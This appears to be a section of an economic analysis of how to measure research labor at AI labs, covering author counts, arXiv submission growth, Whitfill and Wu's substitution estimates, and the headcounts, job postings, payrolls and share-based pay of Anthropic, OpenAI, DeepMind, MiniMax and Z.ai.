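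An error in the starting figure carries over into a simulation that runs forward from it. Suppose real spending rises from $20 billion to $40 billion, but the simulation starts from $5 billion. Spending then appears to grow eightfold instead of twofold, and with λ at 0.75, research would speed up progress by a factor of 4.8 instead of 1.7. A starting figure that is too low therefore makes each researcher look too productive and future progress look too fast, while one that is too high has the opposite effect.

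Whether 50,000 is too low depends on who is counted. It could be reasonable for everyone who does serious AI research, but much too high for the people who work on frontier models. The $100,000 wage is likewise plausible for a worldwide mix of academics, students and company researchers, but well below what frontier labs pay.

### Researchers who don't publish

Besiroglu's count of authors was a natural choice in 2020, when leading companies published much of their best work. For about a decade, these companies had attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. But in February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that, because of the commercial race after ChatGPT, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

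Conference data show a moderate decline in industry involvement in AI papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examines empirical papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share with at least one industry author has fallen notably since peaking between 2018 and 2021, although it was higher in 2024 than in 2014. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14 percent since 2020, while other researchers' engagement with such papers has increased.

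These figures don't show that companies publish fewer papers than they used to, because a smaller share of a fast-growing total can still be more papers. But they may hide a change in who publishes. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, most of the company researchers still included in an author count are not the ones who build frontier models.

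Companies have also become less open about the models themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. OpenAI's score fell from 49 to 35 in a year and Meta's fell by 23 points. One company explained that disclosing training compute and model size could give competitors an idea of its approach. A company with that worry has the same reason to stop its researchers from publishing their methods, although the index does not count papers.

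If companies stop publishing but their models still count toward measured progress, counting authors makes research productivity look too high. Suppose a field has 9,000 academic researchers and 1,000 at companies, all of whom publish. Some years later it has 18,000 academic researchers and 8,000 at companies, but those at companies no longer publish. The workforce has grown 2.6-fold and the number of authors 1.8-fold. If the pace of progress is the same as before, productivity has fallen by 62 percent, but an estimate based on authors would be a fall of only 44 percent.

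The bias is in the other direction if output is measured in papers, as in one of Douglas and Verstyuk's comparisons. Companies' secret research then uses labor without adding to measured output, so productivity looks too low. This could partly explain why papers fall short of Douglas and Verstyuk's prediction in the last decade.

Secrecy may also reduce actual productivity. When labs don't share results, each has to rediscover what the others know, a form of "stepping on toes" duplication. An analyst who sees productivity fall after 2023 would have trouble telling whether the cause was this duplication or a bad count.

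### Papers that take less work

Fewer company researchers now appear in the publication record, but AI tools have made it easier for everyone else to publish. Monthly submissions to arXiv grew about 10 percent a year between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569, then about 40 percent a year to reach 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the increase to AI tools and notes that submissions per author have risen sharply across open repositories.

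闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's main category for artificial intelligence rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. arXiv's moderators complained of thin, narrow papers and of "salami papers", in which authors split one piece of research into several papers.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, which it described as a stopgap. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns submitting. Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

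Some of the growth in AI papers surely reflects more research, but it is hard to say how much. Kusumegi (2025) tried to measure how language models affect scientists' output in general, using the wording of abstracts to find the first paper each author probably wrote with a language model. The analysis initially left out the core AI subfields, to separate the effect of the tools from the rapid growth of AI research. Anyone who uses AI papers to measure research input faces the same problem and can't leave those subfields out.

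The error could be large. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and so rises ninefold in two years, while the actual amount of research in the field doubles, the return to research is 3.2. An analyst who used the sixfold rise in submissions as the input would get 1.2. Inflated paper counts make productivity look too low when papers are the input, as in Bloom and colleagues' cancer study, and too high when papers are the output, as in Douglas and Verstyuk's work.

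Counting unique authors avoids much of this, since someone who used to post two papers a year and now posts six is still one author. Papers are also spread very unequally over authors. But AI tools help people publish who would not have finished a paper before, and each of them counts as much as an experienced researcher. The cap could also raise the count if prolific researchers take on more co-authors so that someone else can submit. These effects make the number of authors grow too fast and productivity look too low, while secrecy does the opposite.

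There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Secrecy removes from the count people at a few companies who contribute a great deal to frontier progress, and easier publishing adds people who may contribute very little. Both happened mostly after 2020, so they have little effect on Besiroglu's estimates, but they are a good reason not to extend his series to the present with the same method.

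### Who is on the author list

Frontier companies still publish technical reports on new models, and one could try to count their researchers from the names listed. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 credits well over 200 people, including staff who worked on deployment, communications and legal questions. The list is longer partly because the project was larger and partly because OpenAI credited more kinds of work.

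If author lists grow because companies credit more kinds of work, the author count rises faster than research labor, and productivity looks lower than it is. A report credited only to the company has the opposite effect because it adds no authors to the count. If a lab switches between these practices, its research staff could appear to multiply or disappear within a year.

Lists that give each person's role are more useful, because one can leave out the lawyers and count the people who designed and ran the experiments. The engineers who keep the training cluster running are harder to classify, because they don't come up with new algorithms, but the researchers could not test any without them.

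## Counting the staff of frontier labs

Company headcounts include researchers who never publish, so they avoid the worst problem with author lists. They also cover the labs that train the most capable models rather than a whole field or occupation. Their main weakness is that they count all employees, from those who design training methods to those who sell subscriptions.

### Labor and compute at four labs

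*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses company headcounts to estimate how easily AI labs can replace compute with labor. This matters because once AI systems do the research, a lab could add a great deal of labor quickly while its stock of chips stayed about the same.

Whitfill and Wu measure how easily labor can replace chips with σ, the elasticity of substitution that Growiec and colleagues estimated for the whole economy. If σ is above one, extra labor can make up for a lack of chips, and progress accelerates when the return to research, λ/β, exceeds one. If σ is below one, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however much labor the lab adds. Progress can then accelerate only if β is negative, meaning each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human staff of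 constant size would then be enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

Their data end in 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The main regressions have 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the stated dates add up to only 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, which sells data on private companies.

Data on pay is harder to find. DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit, show total spending on staff. Whitfill and Wu divide this by headcount to get average pay. For the other years, they infer pay from job postings, news reports and salary websites such as Glassdoor and levels.fyi, and assume that salary is 40 percent of total compensation. They base the price of compute on the rental price of the chips each lab was probably using in a given year,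 adjusted for the chips' speed.

The regression relies on the same assumption as cost shares do, that labs minimize costs. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab that does so moves toward compute, and σ determines how far:

ln(K / H) = σ · ln(w / r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the rental price of a unit of compute. One can estimate σ from how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to labor. Each lab has its own constant, which accounts for any permanent difference between the labs.

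The estimate is 2.58, well above one. At that value, a lab will use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halves relative to wages.

Whitfill and Wu then try a second version, because the first ignores the size of the models. A lab that trains larger models may need larger experiments to test an idea. They replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is how many training runs at the scale of its current models the lab could do with its research compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that staff and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so hiring more researchers without running more experiments would add nothing.

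### Why the two estimates diverge

Both estimates are consistent with the same history, in which labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than wages. In the first, compute became much cheaper relative to labor, but labs bought so much more of it that its share of spending still rose. This happens only if labs can readily substitute compute for people.

In the second version, the lab buys experiments near the frontier. Each unit of compute got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the cost of a single run rose every year, and faster than wages. Spending shifted toward the input that was becoming more expensive. A lab does that when it can't easily replace the input with labor, so the same shift now implies that compute and labor are complements.

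The second version has a further problem because the same figures appear on both sides of its equation. Whitfill and Wu have no direct data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab in every year, but training compute is also an explanatory variable in the regression. This overlap is partly why the regression explains 98 percent of the variation. Once the shared figures cancel out, it shows only that relative wages help little in predicting a lab's headcount if its training compute is already known.

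The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, since a constant ratio of research to training compute is always enough for the same number of runs. If staff and experiments had to grow in fixed proportions, the labs' staffs would not have grown either, but they grew many times over. Suppose a lab's staff doubles every year while the price of a frontier run triples relative to wages. With the number of experiments fixed, the model then implies a σ of 0.63. The regression can give a different answer because it estimates the effect of training compute separately, even though σ also determines that effect in the model. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. Staff and experiments may well be complements, but a σ of zero is hard to believe.

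The first estimate is not very firm either. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a standard error of about 0.67, so a true value of one or less is quite possible. It drops to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below the threshold of one. The estimate changes less when they use only DeepMind, which has the best pay data (2.30), or leave out 2024, when AI tools may already have contributed to research (2.64).

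Errors in the headcounts probably don't explain the gap between the two versions. In the years for which Whitfill and Wu calculate the wage from a lab's accounts, a headcount that is 10 percent too high makes both compute per employee and the average wage about 9 percent too low. Because such errors change both by the same proportion, they pull any estimate of σ toward one. Better headcounts might therefore move the two versions' estimates further apart.

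### Two ratios that may not be constant

PitchBook does not separate researchers and engineers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio between the two groups stayed constant, in which case counting everyone does not bias the estimate. If the research share fell, however, the number of researchers grew more slowly than the headcount, and compute per researcher grew faster than the data show. The first estimate of σ would then be too low. Estimated growth in research productivity would also be too low, because the headcount would overstate the growth of research labor.

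The other constant ratio, between research and training compute, comes from a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute in 2024 for every three on training. Denain and Wu (2026) later estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year, with only 9.6 percent going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. That is more than nine dollars of other research compute for each dollar of final training, compared with 33 cents per dollar of training in the press report.

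Definitions may explain part of this gap, since "training" in the press report could include more than final runs. But Whitfill and Wu apply the ratio to the compute of released models, which is close to what Denain and Wu mean by final training. Denain and Wu also measure dollars, and labs use their chips less fully in experiments than in final runs, so the gap is smaller when measured in calculations performed.

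An error in the level of the ratio would not affect either estimate of σ, because the regression's constant absorbs it. A permanent difference between labs would not affect the estimates either. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu examine, spent 22.6 and 12.3 percent of their research compute budgets on final runs, or roughly $3.40 and $7.10 on other research for each dollar of final training. Only a change in the ratio within a lab over time would bias the results, and Denain and Wu have data for just one period for each company.

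Still, the ratio differs almost threefold between companies at about the same time, so OpenAI's is unlikely to have stayed constant from 2016 to 2024, while the company grew from a small nonprofit into one of the largest buyers of compute. A rising ratio would increase the first estimate of σ. It could also make the second version more plausible, because the number of near-frontier experiments would have grown along with the staff.

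### Press reports and market-research estimates

Apart from PitchBook and its competitors, the main public source of headcounts is the database that Epoch AI launched in September 2025. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes how frontier companies grew from small startups to employers of thousands. Epoch AI takes its data from established news outlets and from statements by the companies and their executives. It avoids proprietary databases so that anyone can check the sources. It looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff.

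Few staff counts of frontier labs exist. Epoch AI had 51 staff records for all companies together, and the example in its documentation is a count of 52 people at OpenAI in 2016. By February 2023 OpenAI had 375 employees, growth of about 35 percent a year. Hiring then sped up sharply. Pasricha (2023) reported in The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that OpenAI had reached 770 employees by late that year, while Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 since January.

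Press counts up to September 2025 imply that staff grew about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold a year at Anthropic, while market-research estimates imply 2.0-fold and 2.4-fold. For OpenAI, the two agreed until the end of 2023, but after that the press counts were only about half the market-research estimates, which put its staff at about 7,400 in September 2025. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

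Nobody outside the market-research firms knows exactly why the figures differ, because the firms don't fully publish their methods. They can draw on LinkedIn profiles, surveys of companies and news reports. Profiles could easily inflate a count, since contractors may list the company as their employer and people who leave may not update their pages right away. News reports can make a count too low, because a journalist may repeat a figure that is several months old. At a company that doubles its staff every year, a six-month-old count is about 30 percent too low.

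Market-research figures are also hard to date. Some specify only a year, and assigning them to a different month can change the estimated growth factor by as much as 0.4, for example from 2.0 to 2.4.

Estimates of the return to research vary considerably with the source of the headcounts. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and staff is the only input, OpenAI's growth rate gives a return of 2.1 with press counts and 1.6 with market-research estimates. For Anthropic, press counts give the lower return, 1.0, compared with about 1.3 from market research. We therefore can't correct for the source by assuming that one of them always overstates staff growth.

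Comparisons between labs are even less reliable. For Google, Epoch AI counts the staff of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI division, while the OpenAI count includes support staff whose counterparts at Google work in other divisions. DeepMind also merged with another research group, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, so a series that follows DeepMind through the merger can show a jump in staff even if Google as a whole hired no one.

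Outsourcing causes a similar problem. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, such as labeling examples for training, in March 2026. Other labs tend to buy this work from contractors, who don't appear in a count of permanent staff.

Measured growth also depends on whether one counts a single lab or several. The market-research estimates for September 2025 were about 7,400 people at OpenAI (growing 2.0-fold a year), 6,700 at DeepMind (1.4-fold) and 2,300 at Anthropic (2.4-fold). At those rates, the combined staff of the three labs grew about 1.7-fold in a year. Anthropic's growth is a poor guide to the frontier as a whole because it started from a small base, as Intel did among chip makers. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's headcount rises by one,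 but the number of people working on frontier models stays the same.

### The latest figure for Anthropic

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives more recent but indirect evidence of Anthropic's headcount. It reports revenue per employee of $6.6 million at the end of September 2026, calculated by dividing revenue over the previous twelve months by the most recently reported annual headcount.

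*AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $3.4 billion in the second half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and told investors to expect $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Probably a little over $2 billion of the 2025 revenue came in the last three months of the year. Revenue for the twelve months through September 2026 is therefore about $35 billion, which implies a staff of roughly 5,300.

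The date of the headcount is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that staff figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are less recent than revenue figures. Starting from late 2023, Anthropic's staff grew about 2.8-fold a year if it had 5,300 employees in September 2026, or about fourfold a year if it had that many in December 2025. The later date seems more likely, because the market-research estimate for September 2025 was 2,300, and a company of that size would struggle to more than double in three months.

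### Research staff within the total

None of these counts shows how many employees do research. Job postings give some indication of how the mix of staff is changing. Denain and Hutcheson classified the openings at several leading labs in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs had risen in a year from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

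Many of the new jobs are technical but have little to do with research. Engineers who help customers use the companies' products accounted for 11 percent of openings at Anthropic, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and 17 percent at OpenAI, up from 11 percent. A count of everyone with "engineer" in their title would include these people, so it would also grow faster than research staff.

To see how such a change affects the estimates, suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 50 percent of whom do research. A year later it has 2,500, 40 percent of whom do research. Total staff has grown 2.5-fold, but research staff has only doubled, from 500 to 1,000. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same year and labor is the only input, the return to research is 1.2 based on total staff and 1.6 based on research staff.

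The research share falls only modestly in this example because researchers make up a third of the 1,500 additional employees. If only 12 percent of them were researchers, as in Anthropic's postings, the lab would end the year with 680 researchers, 36 percent more than before, and the return would be 3.6.

That is probably too extreme, because openings are a poor measure of hiring. A single advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none, as Denain and Hutcheson point out. Labs may also recruit researchers without advertising. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found only seven research postings for OpenAI's ten named research teams. It suggests that the company may have been recruiting privately, that the teams may already have been full, or that the company may have turned from research to products.

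On the other hand, some research openings replace people who have left, so they don't add to the number of researchers. The size of the bias is unclear, but the rise in sales jobs is large enough that the research share of staff at both companies has probably fallen. The same may not be true of every lab. Epoch AI found that postings at Chinese startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot focus narrowly on improving language models or building products on them, so total staff may be a better guide to research labor there.

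The definition of research also affects the shares. OpenAI's 21 openings for its own chip project made up 3 percent of its listings, which suggests about 700 listings, around 50 of them in research. Whether chip designers count as researchers depends on the purpose of the estimate. Their work may eventually give the lab cheaper compute, but it does not improve algorithmic efficiency, so an estimate of progress in algorithms should leave them out. That estimate should probably include the engineers who build the practice environments where models learn new skills, even if the company lists them under another heading.

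If the research share has fallen, published estimates that rely on total staff, such as Tadepalli's return of 1.07, are too low. The size of the correction is a guess, because Denain and Hutcheson's figures cover only one year and Tadepalli's sources for staff growth are older. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which should at least show whether the shift toward sales continues.

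The correction is much smaller when compute also counts as an input. If compute makes up 70 percent of the hypothetical lab's research spending and triples over the year, the return is 1.05 based on total staff and 1.12 based on research staff.

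## Payrolls and cost shares in company accounts

A headcount gives a trainee the same weight as the leader of a research team. Workers can instead be weighted by their pay, as statistical agencies have long done to measure labor across whole economies. A few AI companies now publish accounts that include their payrolls. Some of these accounts also show how spending divides between staff and compute, which is needed to combine the two into a single measure of research effort.

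### The payroll-weighted index

Agencies such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sort workers into groups, for example by age and education. They work out how fast each group's hours grew and average the growth rates, weighting each group by its share of total pay. Because the shares shift over time, they use the average of a group's share at the start and at the end of the period. For two groups, with people in place of hours, the formula is

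ln(growth of labor) = (average pay share of group 1 × ln(growth of group 1)) + (average pay share of group 2 × ln(growth of group 2))

where each "growth" is a factor, such as 2 for a doubling. The reasoning is the same as for cost shares, applied to kinds of worker instead of to labor and compute.

A hypothetical lab has 100 senior researchers who earn $3 million each and 400 juniors who earn $750,000 each, so each group costs $300 million, or half the payroll. A year later, the lab has 120 seniors and 880 juniors at the same pay. The seniors' share of the payroll has fallen to 35 percent, so the average of their starting and ending shares is 43 percent, and the juniors' average is 57 percent. The number of seniors grew 1.2-fold and the number of juniors 2.2-fold. The average of the logarithms of these growth factors, weighted by the average payroll shares, is 0.53, which means that labor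 grew 1.7-fold.

Headcount doubled over the same year. Agencies treat the difference between growth in headcount and growth in the index as a change in labor quality, which here fell by 15 percent per person. If algorithmic efficiency tripled and labor were the only input, the return to research would be 1.6 using headcount and 2.1 using the index.

"Quality" here means only the mix of groups. If the 480 additional juniors are weaker than the first 400 but earn the same, the index doesn't reflect the difference. Narrower groups reduce the problem but require more detailed pay data. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers, so that analysts could treat them as different inputs.

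### What happens when pay rises

Suppose the lab also doubles everyone's pay, so its payroll rises 3.4-fold, from $600 million to $2.04 billion. The method of Bloom and colleagues divides payroll by an outside wage, which hasn't changed, so research labor also appears to grow 3.4-fold. The index still rises 1.7-fold, because a uniform raise doesn't change any group's share of pay. If efficiency triples, the return to research is 2.1 using the index but 0.9 using the wage-based count, which is below the threshold of one.

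Whether the index or the wage-based count is right depends on why pay doubled, which the payroll does not show. If the lab raised pay to match a rival's offers to the same researchers, the index is right. If it replaced each researcher with someone who gets twice as much done, the wage-based count is right and the index misses half the growth, because it counts a senior researcher as the same amount of labor in both years.

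Uneven raises do affect the index. If only the seniors' pay doubles, it shows 1.6-fold growth instead of 1.7-fold, even though the same people work at the lab, because the juniors, whose numbers grew faster, now have a smaller weight. This change is an error if the raise reflects a shortage of senior people, but a correction if they were underpaid before. Which one applies depends on how closely top pay follows ability. Either way the effect is small, whereas the wage-based count would show 2.3-fold growth.

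### Spending at three companies

Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from documents the companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
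| Compute to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including all other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute made up 70 percent of all spending at Anthropic, 57 percent at MiniMax and 62 percent at Z.ai. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* suggests that compute was also OpenAI's largest expense, but leaves the company out because reports of its finances are less clear.

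At both Chinese companies, research compute cost more than the entire staff, about 3.0 times as much at MiniMax and 2.5 times at Z.ai. If every employee did research, and staff and compute were the only inputs, labor's cost share would be 25 percent at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai. The true shares are probably lower, since some employees work in sales or accounting.

The Anthropic figure is much weaker evidence about labor, because it is what remains after subtracting compute. Epoch AI started from press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025, which showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion and so implied expenses of $9.7 billion. It then subtracted $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for serving users, which it inferred from a reported gross margin of 40 percent. The remaining $2.9 billion covers salaries along with marketing, offices,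 lawyers and everything else.

Errors in the other figures therefore carry over into the staff figure, which is the remainder. For instance, if the cost of serving users included some customer support, the true remainder is larger. The loss also excludes interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, and companies often leave share-based pay out of such measures too. Epoch AI means to include share-based pay, but calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because it can't be sure which accounting the press reports used. Anthropic (2026) announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus for a stock market listing, so the 2025 projections predate the accounts it prepared for investors.

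On these figures, labor's cost share at Anthropic was at most 41 percent, and only if the entire $2.9 billion remainder paid for research staff. That would be about $1.3 million for each of the roughly 2,300 employees in the market-research estimate. This is possible at a company that pays partly in shares, but a good part of the money probably went to other things.

### Research pay at MiniMax

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 415 full-time employees at the end of the year and $84.3 million in pay for the year, including share-based pay. That total is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of $48 million for the first nine months. MiniMax reports $35.9 million for the first half, so Epoch AI's figure would imply only about $12 million in the third quarter and $36 million in the fourth. Epoch AI's figure probably omits some pay, perhaps that of the directors.

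The annual report also gives enough detail to estimate the cost of research staff. MiniMax spent $252.8 million on research and development in 2025. Of that, $194.2 million went to things other than staff, depreciation and amortization, which leaves $58.6 million for those three. Depreciation for the whole company was $2.7 million, so pay for research staff must have been between about $56 million and $59 million, or 22 to 23 percent of research spending. The same calculation gives 23 to 24 percent for 2024.

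MiniMax's research pay grew by about 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, while its total pay grew by 54 percent. Research staff's share of the payroll fell from roughly 80 percent to about two thirds. The company attributes part of the rise in its administrative costs to more staff and more share-based pay for administrators. Using total payroll to measure research labor would therefore overstate its growth, much as counting all employees does when a lab expands its sales team.

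Research spending rose much faster in 2026. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts it at $296.9 million for the half year, 2.4 times as much as a year earlier, mainly because of cloud computing for training. Pay for all 568 employees was $68.9 million, so pay for research staff was at most 23 percent of research spending. If they still received two thirds of all pay, it was about 16 percent.

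MiniMax's reported staff costs leave out some of the labor behind its models. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that the company outsources data labeling and content moderation. Labeling contributes to training, so at least part of this work is research labor, but its cost appears among purchases from other companies.

Whether a company rents or buys its compute also affects the shares. MiniMax has rented nearly all of its compute, and it records the rent as an expense when it uses the chips. If it bought chips, it would spread their cost over several years, so in a year of heavy buying the accounts would show less compute than the company paid for, and labor's share would look too high. MiniMax may be starting to buy, since the value of its property and equipment rose from $1.6 million to $74.9 million in the first half of 2026. Z.ai seems to have moved from buying toward renting.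 ChinaTalk found sellers of computing hardware among Z.ai's largest suppliers in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 the top five were all cloud providers.

Differences in local pay also make it hard to compare the size of labor inputs between countries. MiniMax paid about $200,000 per employee in 2025, while Anthropic may have paid as much as $1.3 million. Dividing both payrolls by the American graduate wage would count one person at Anthropic as up to six at MiniMax. Some of that gap may reflect ability, but researchers in Shanghai and San Francisco also work in different labor markets. This matters less for growth rates, as long as the gap in pay for similar people stays about the same.

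### DeepMind's UK accounts

DeepMind has published accounts for much longer than the Chinese companies have, and Whitfill and Wu used its accounts to calculate its average pay. The accounts cover DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company that does research for other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and charges them for it.

DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists £1,012 million in "staff costs and other related costs", up 22 percent from £826 million in 2023. DeepMind has no direct employees, because other Alphabet companies employ its workforce and bill it for them. The accounts don't include a headcount, so average pay can't be calculated from them alone.

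Matching DeepMind's payroll to its headcount became harder after the 2023 merger with Google Brain. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) describes the merger as having no impact on the British company's operations that year, so a headcount for Google DeepMind that includes the former Brain researchers may cover many people whose pay is not in the British accounts. Dividing the British payroll by that headcount would understate average pay and make it seem to drop in the year of the merger.

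The accounts are also a poor source of cost shares. Staff costs rose from 59 percent of DeepMind's administrative expenses in 2023 to 91 percent in 2024, mainly because other expenses fell from £564 million to £102 million, not because labor became more important to its research. DeepMind attributes the fall to lower charges from other Alphabet companies. If Alphabet changes which subsidiary pays for a service, the shares change even if the researchers use just as much of it.

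DeepMind's total administrative expenses were £1,254 million in 2021, £1,010 million in 2022, £1,391 million in 2023 and £1,114 million in 2024. The amount of research it did surely did not vary this much, so total expenses are a poor measure of research. Revenue is no better, because it consists of what other Alphabet companies pay for the research, including a profit margin. Revenue fell by 13 percent in 2024 while staff costs rose.

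### The older estimate of one third

Before these companies' accounts were available, the main evidence on labor's share of costs came from estimates for individual models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, who estimated that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training a model.

That is well above the 22 to 23 percent for MiniMax in 2025, but the older figure is for particular models, whereas MiniMax's research budget covers language, video, speech and music models, including work that never led to a product. Pay at MiniMax is also low by American standards, which reduces labor's share if compute costs about the same in China and the United States.

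Anthropic is a closer comparison. If labor's share there had been a third in 2025, research staff would have cost about $2.05 billion, half as much as research compute. That would be 71 percent of the remaining costs, which also include sales staff, marketing and rent. This is possible, but a labor share somewhat below a third seems more likely.

Labor's share has probably fallen further since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at close to $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If 60 percent of that quarterly bill was for research, as in 2025, research compute cost about $24 billion a year. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees, judging by its revenue per employee. For labor's share to be a third, the average employee would have to cost $2.3 million a year, even if all of them did research.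 Only very large stock awards could bring the average that high.

The exact labor share has little effect on the estimated return to research as long as staff and compute grow at similar rates. If staff doubles while compute and efficiency both triple, the return is 1.14 with a labor share of one third and 1.06 with a share of 16 percent. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their own calibration that staff and compute both triple every year, so the shares don't affect the result. With efficiency also tripling, they get a return of one.

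The share matters much more for predicting the effect of adding labor to a lab without adding chips. If the share stays constant as labor grows, doubling labor would raise research effort by about 26 percent with a labor share of one third, but by only about 12 percent with a share of 16 percent. An old estimate of the share could therefore make the benefit of extra researchers look about twice as large as it is.

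### Share-based pay

Leaving share awards out would seriously understate labor costs, because these awards can make up most of a researcher's pay. Whitfill and Wu assumed salary was 40 percent of total pay. But the cost a company records for share awards can change a great deal even when the amount of work stays the same.

MiniMax accounts for share awards in the usual way. An outside valuer estimates what an award is worth on the day the company grants it, and the company records this amount as a cost over the period the employee must stay to receive all the shares. It does not revise the value if the share price changes later.

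Suppose a lab promises a researcher 4,000 shares over four years when a share is worth $100. If it spreads the cost evenly, it records $100,000 a year. Two years later, when a share is worth $300, the lab hires an equally good researcher on the same terms. It records $300,000 a year for the new researcher and still $100,000 for the first. A payroll-based measure then gives the new researcher's share pay three times the weight of the first's. The two would count equally if the lab had set awards in dollars and given the new researcher a third as many shares.

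Neither the value at grant nor the current value is clearly the better measure of labor. The value at grant is closer to what the lab agreed to pay for the researcher's time. But by the second year, the first researcher is receiving shares worth $300,000 a year, and a rival would have to compensate for the unvested shares the researcher would lose by leaving. The current value is therefore the better measure of what it costs to hire such a person today.

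In MiniMax's accounts, payroll growth depends heavily on whether share awards are counted. Share-based pay rose from $6.8 million in 2024 to $24.0 million in 2025, and total pay grew by 54 percent with share awards but 26 percent without them. In the first half of 2026, share-based pay was $28.2 million, or 41 percent of all pay, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Total pay was 1.9 times its level in the first half of 2025 with share awards and 1.4 times without them.

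The company's valuation was also rising quickly. MiniMax recorded a loss of $1.6 billion in 2025, mainly because its investors' preferred shares, which it had to treat as debt, had become more valuable. Some of the increase in share-based pay may come from larger awards or more recipients, but it isn't possible to separate these causes from the higher valuation using the totals alone.

Share awards may also have contributed to the swings in DeepMind's expenses. DeepMind attributed the fall in 2022 to lower staff costs, including stock-based compensation, and related charges. Alphabet's share price fell steeply that year. A smaller workforce could also have reduced staff costs, but an analyst who divided the payroll by a wage would have treated the whole drop as a loss of researchers.

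The timing of the recorded cost can also be misleading. When awards depend on the company reaching a target, the company estimates how many awards employees will eventually receive. If it revises the estimate, it records the correction for earlier years in the current year. If it cancels an award, it records all of the remaining cost immediately, so a lab's recorded pay can jump in a year when its staff lose shares.

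Pay is a poor measure of how much founders contribute, because most of their reward comes from shares they already own. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, chief executive and chief technology officer, has published about 200 academic papers, but his recorded pay in 2025 was $241,000, with no share options. The company's heads of language-model and visual-model research received $896,000 and $1.3 million, mostly in options. Weighting by pay would count Yan as less than a third of either of them.

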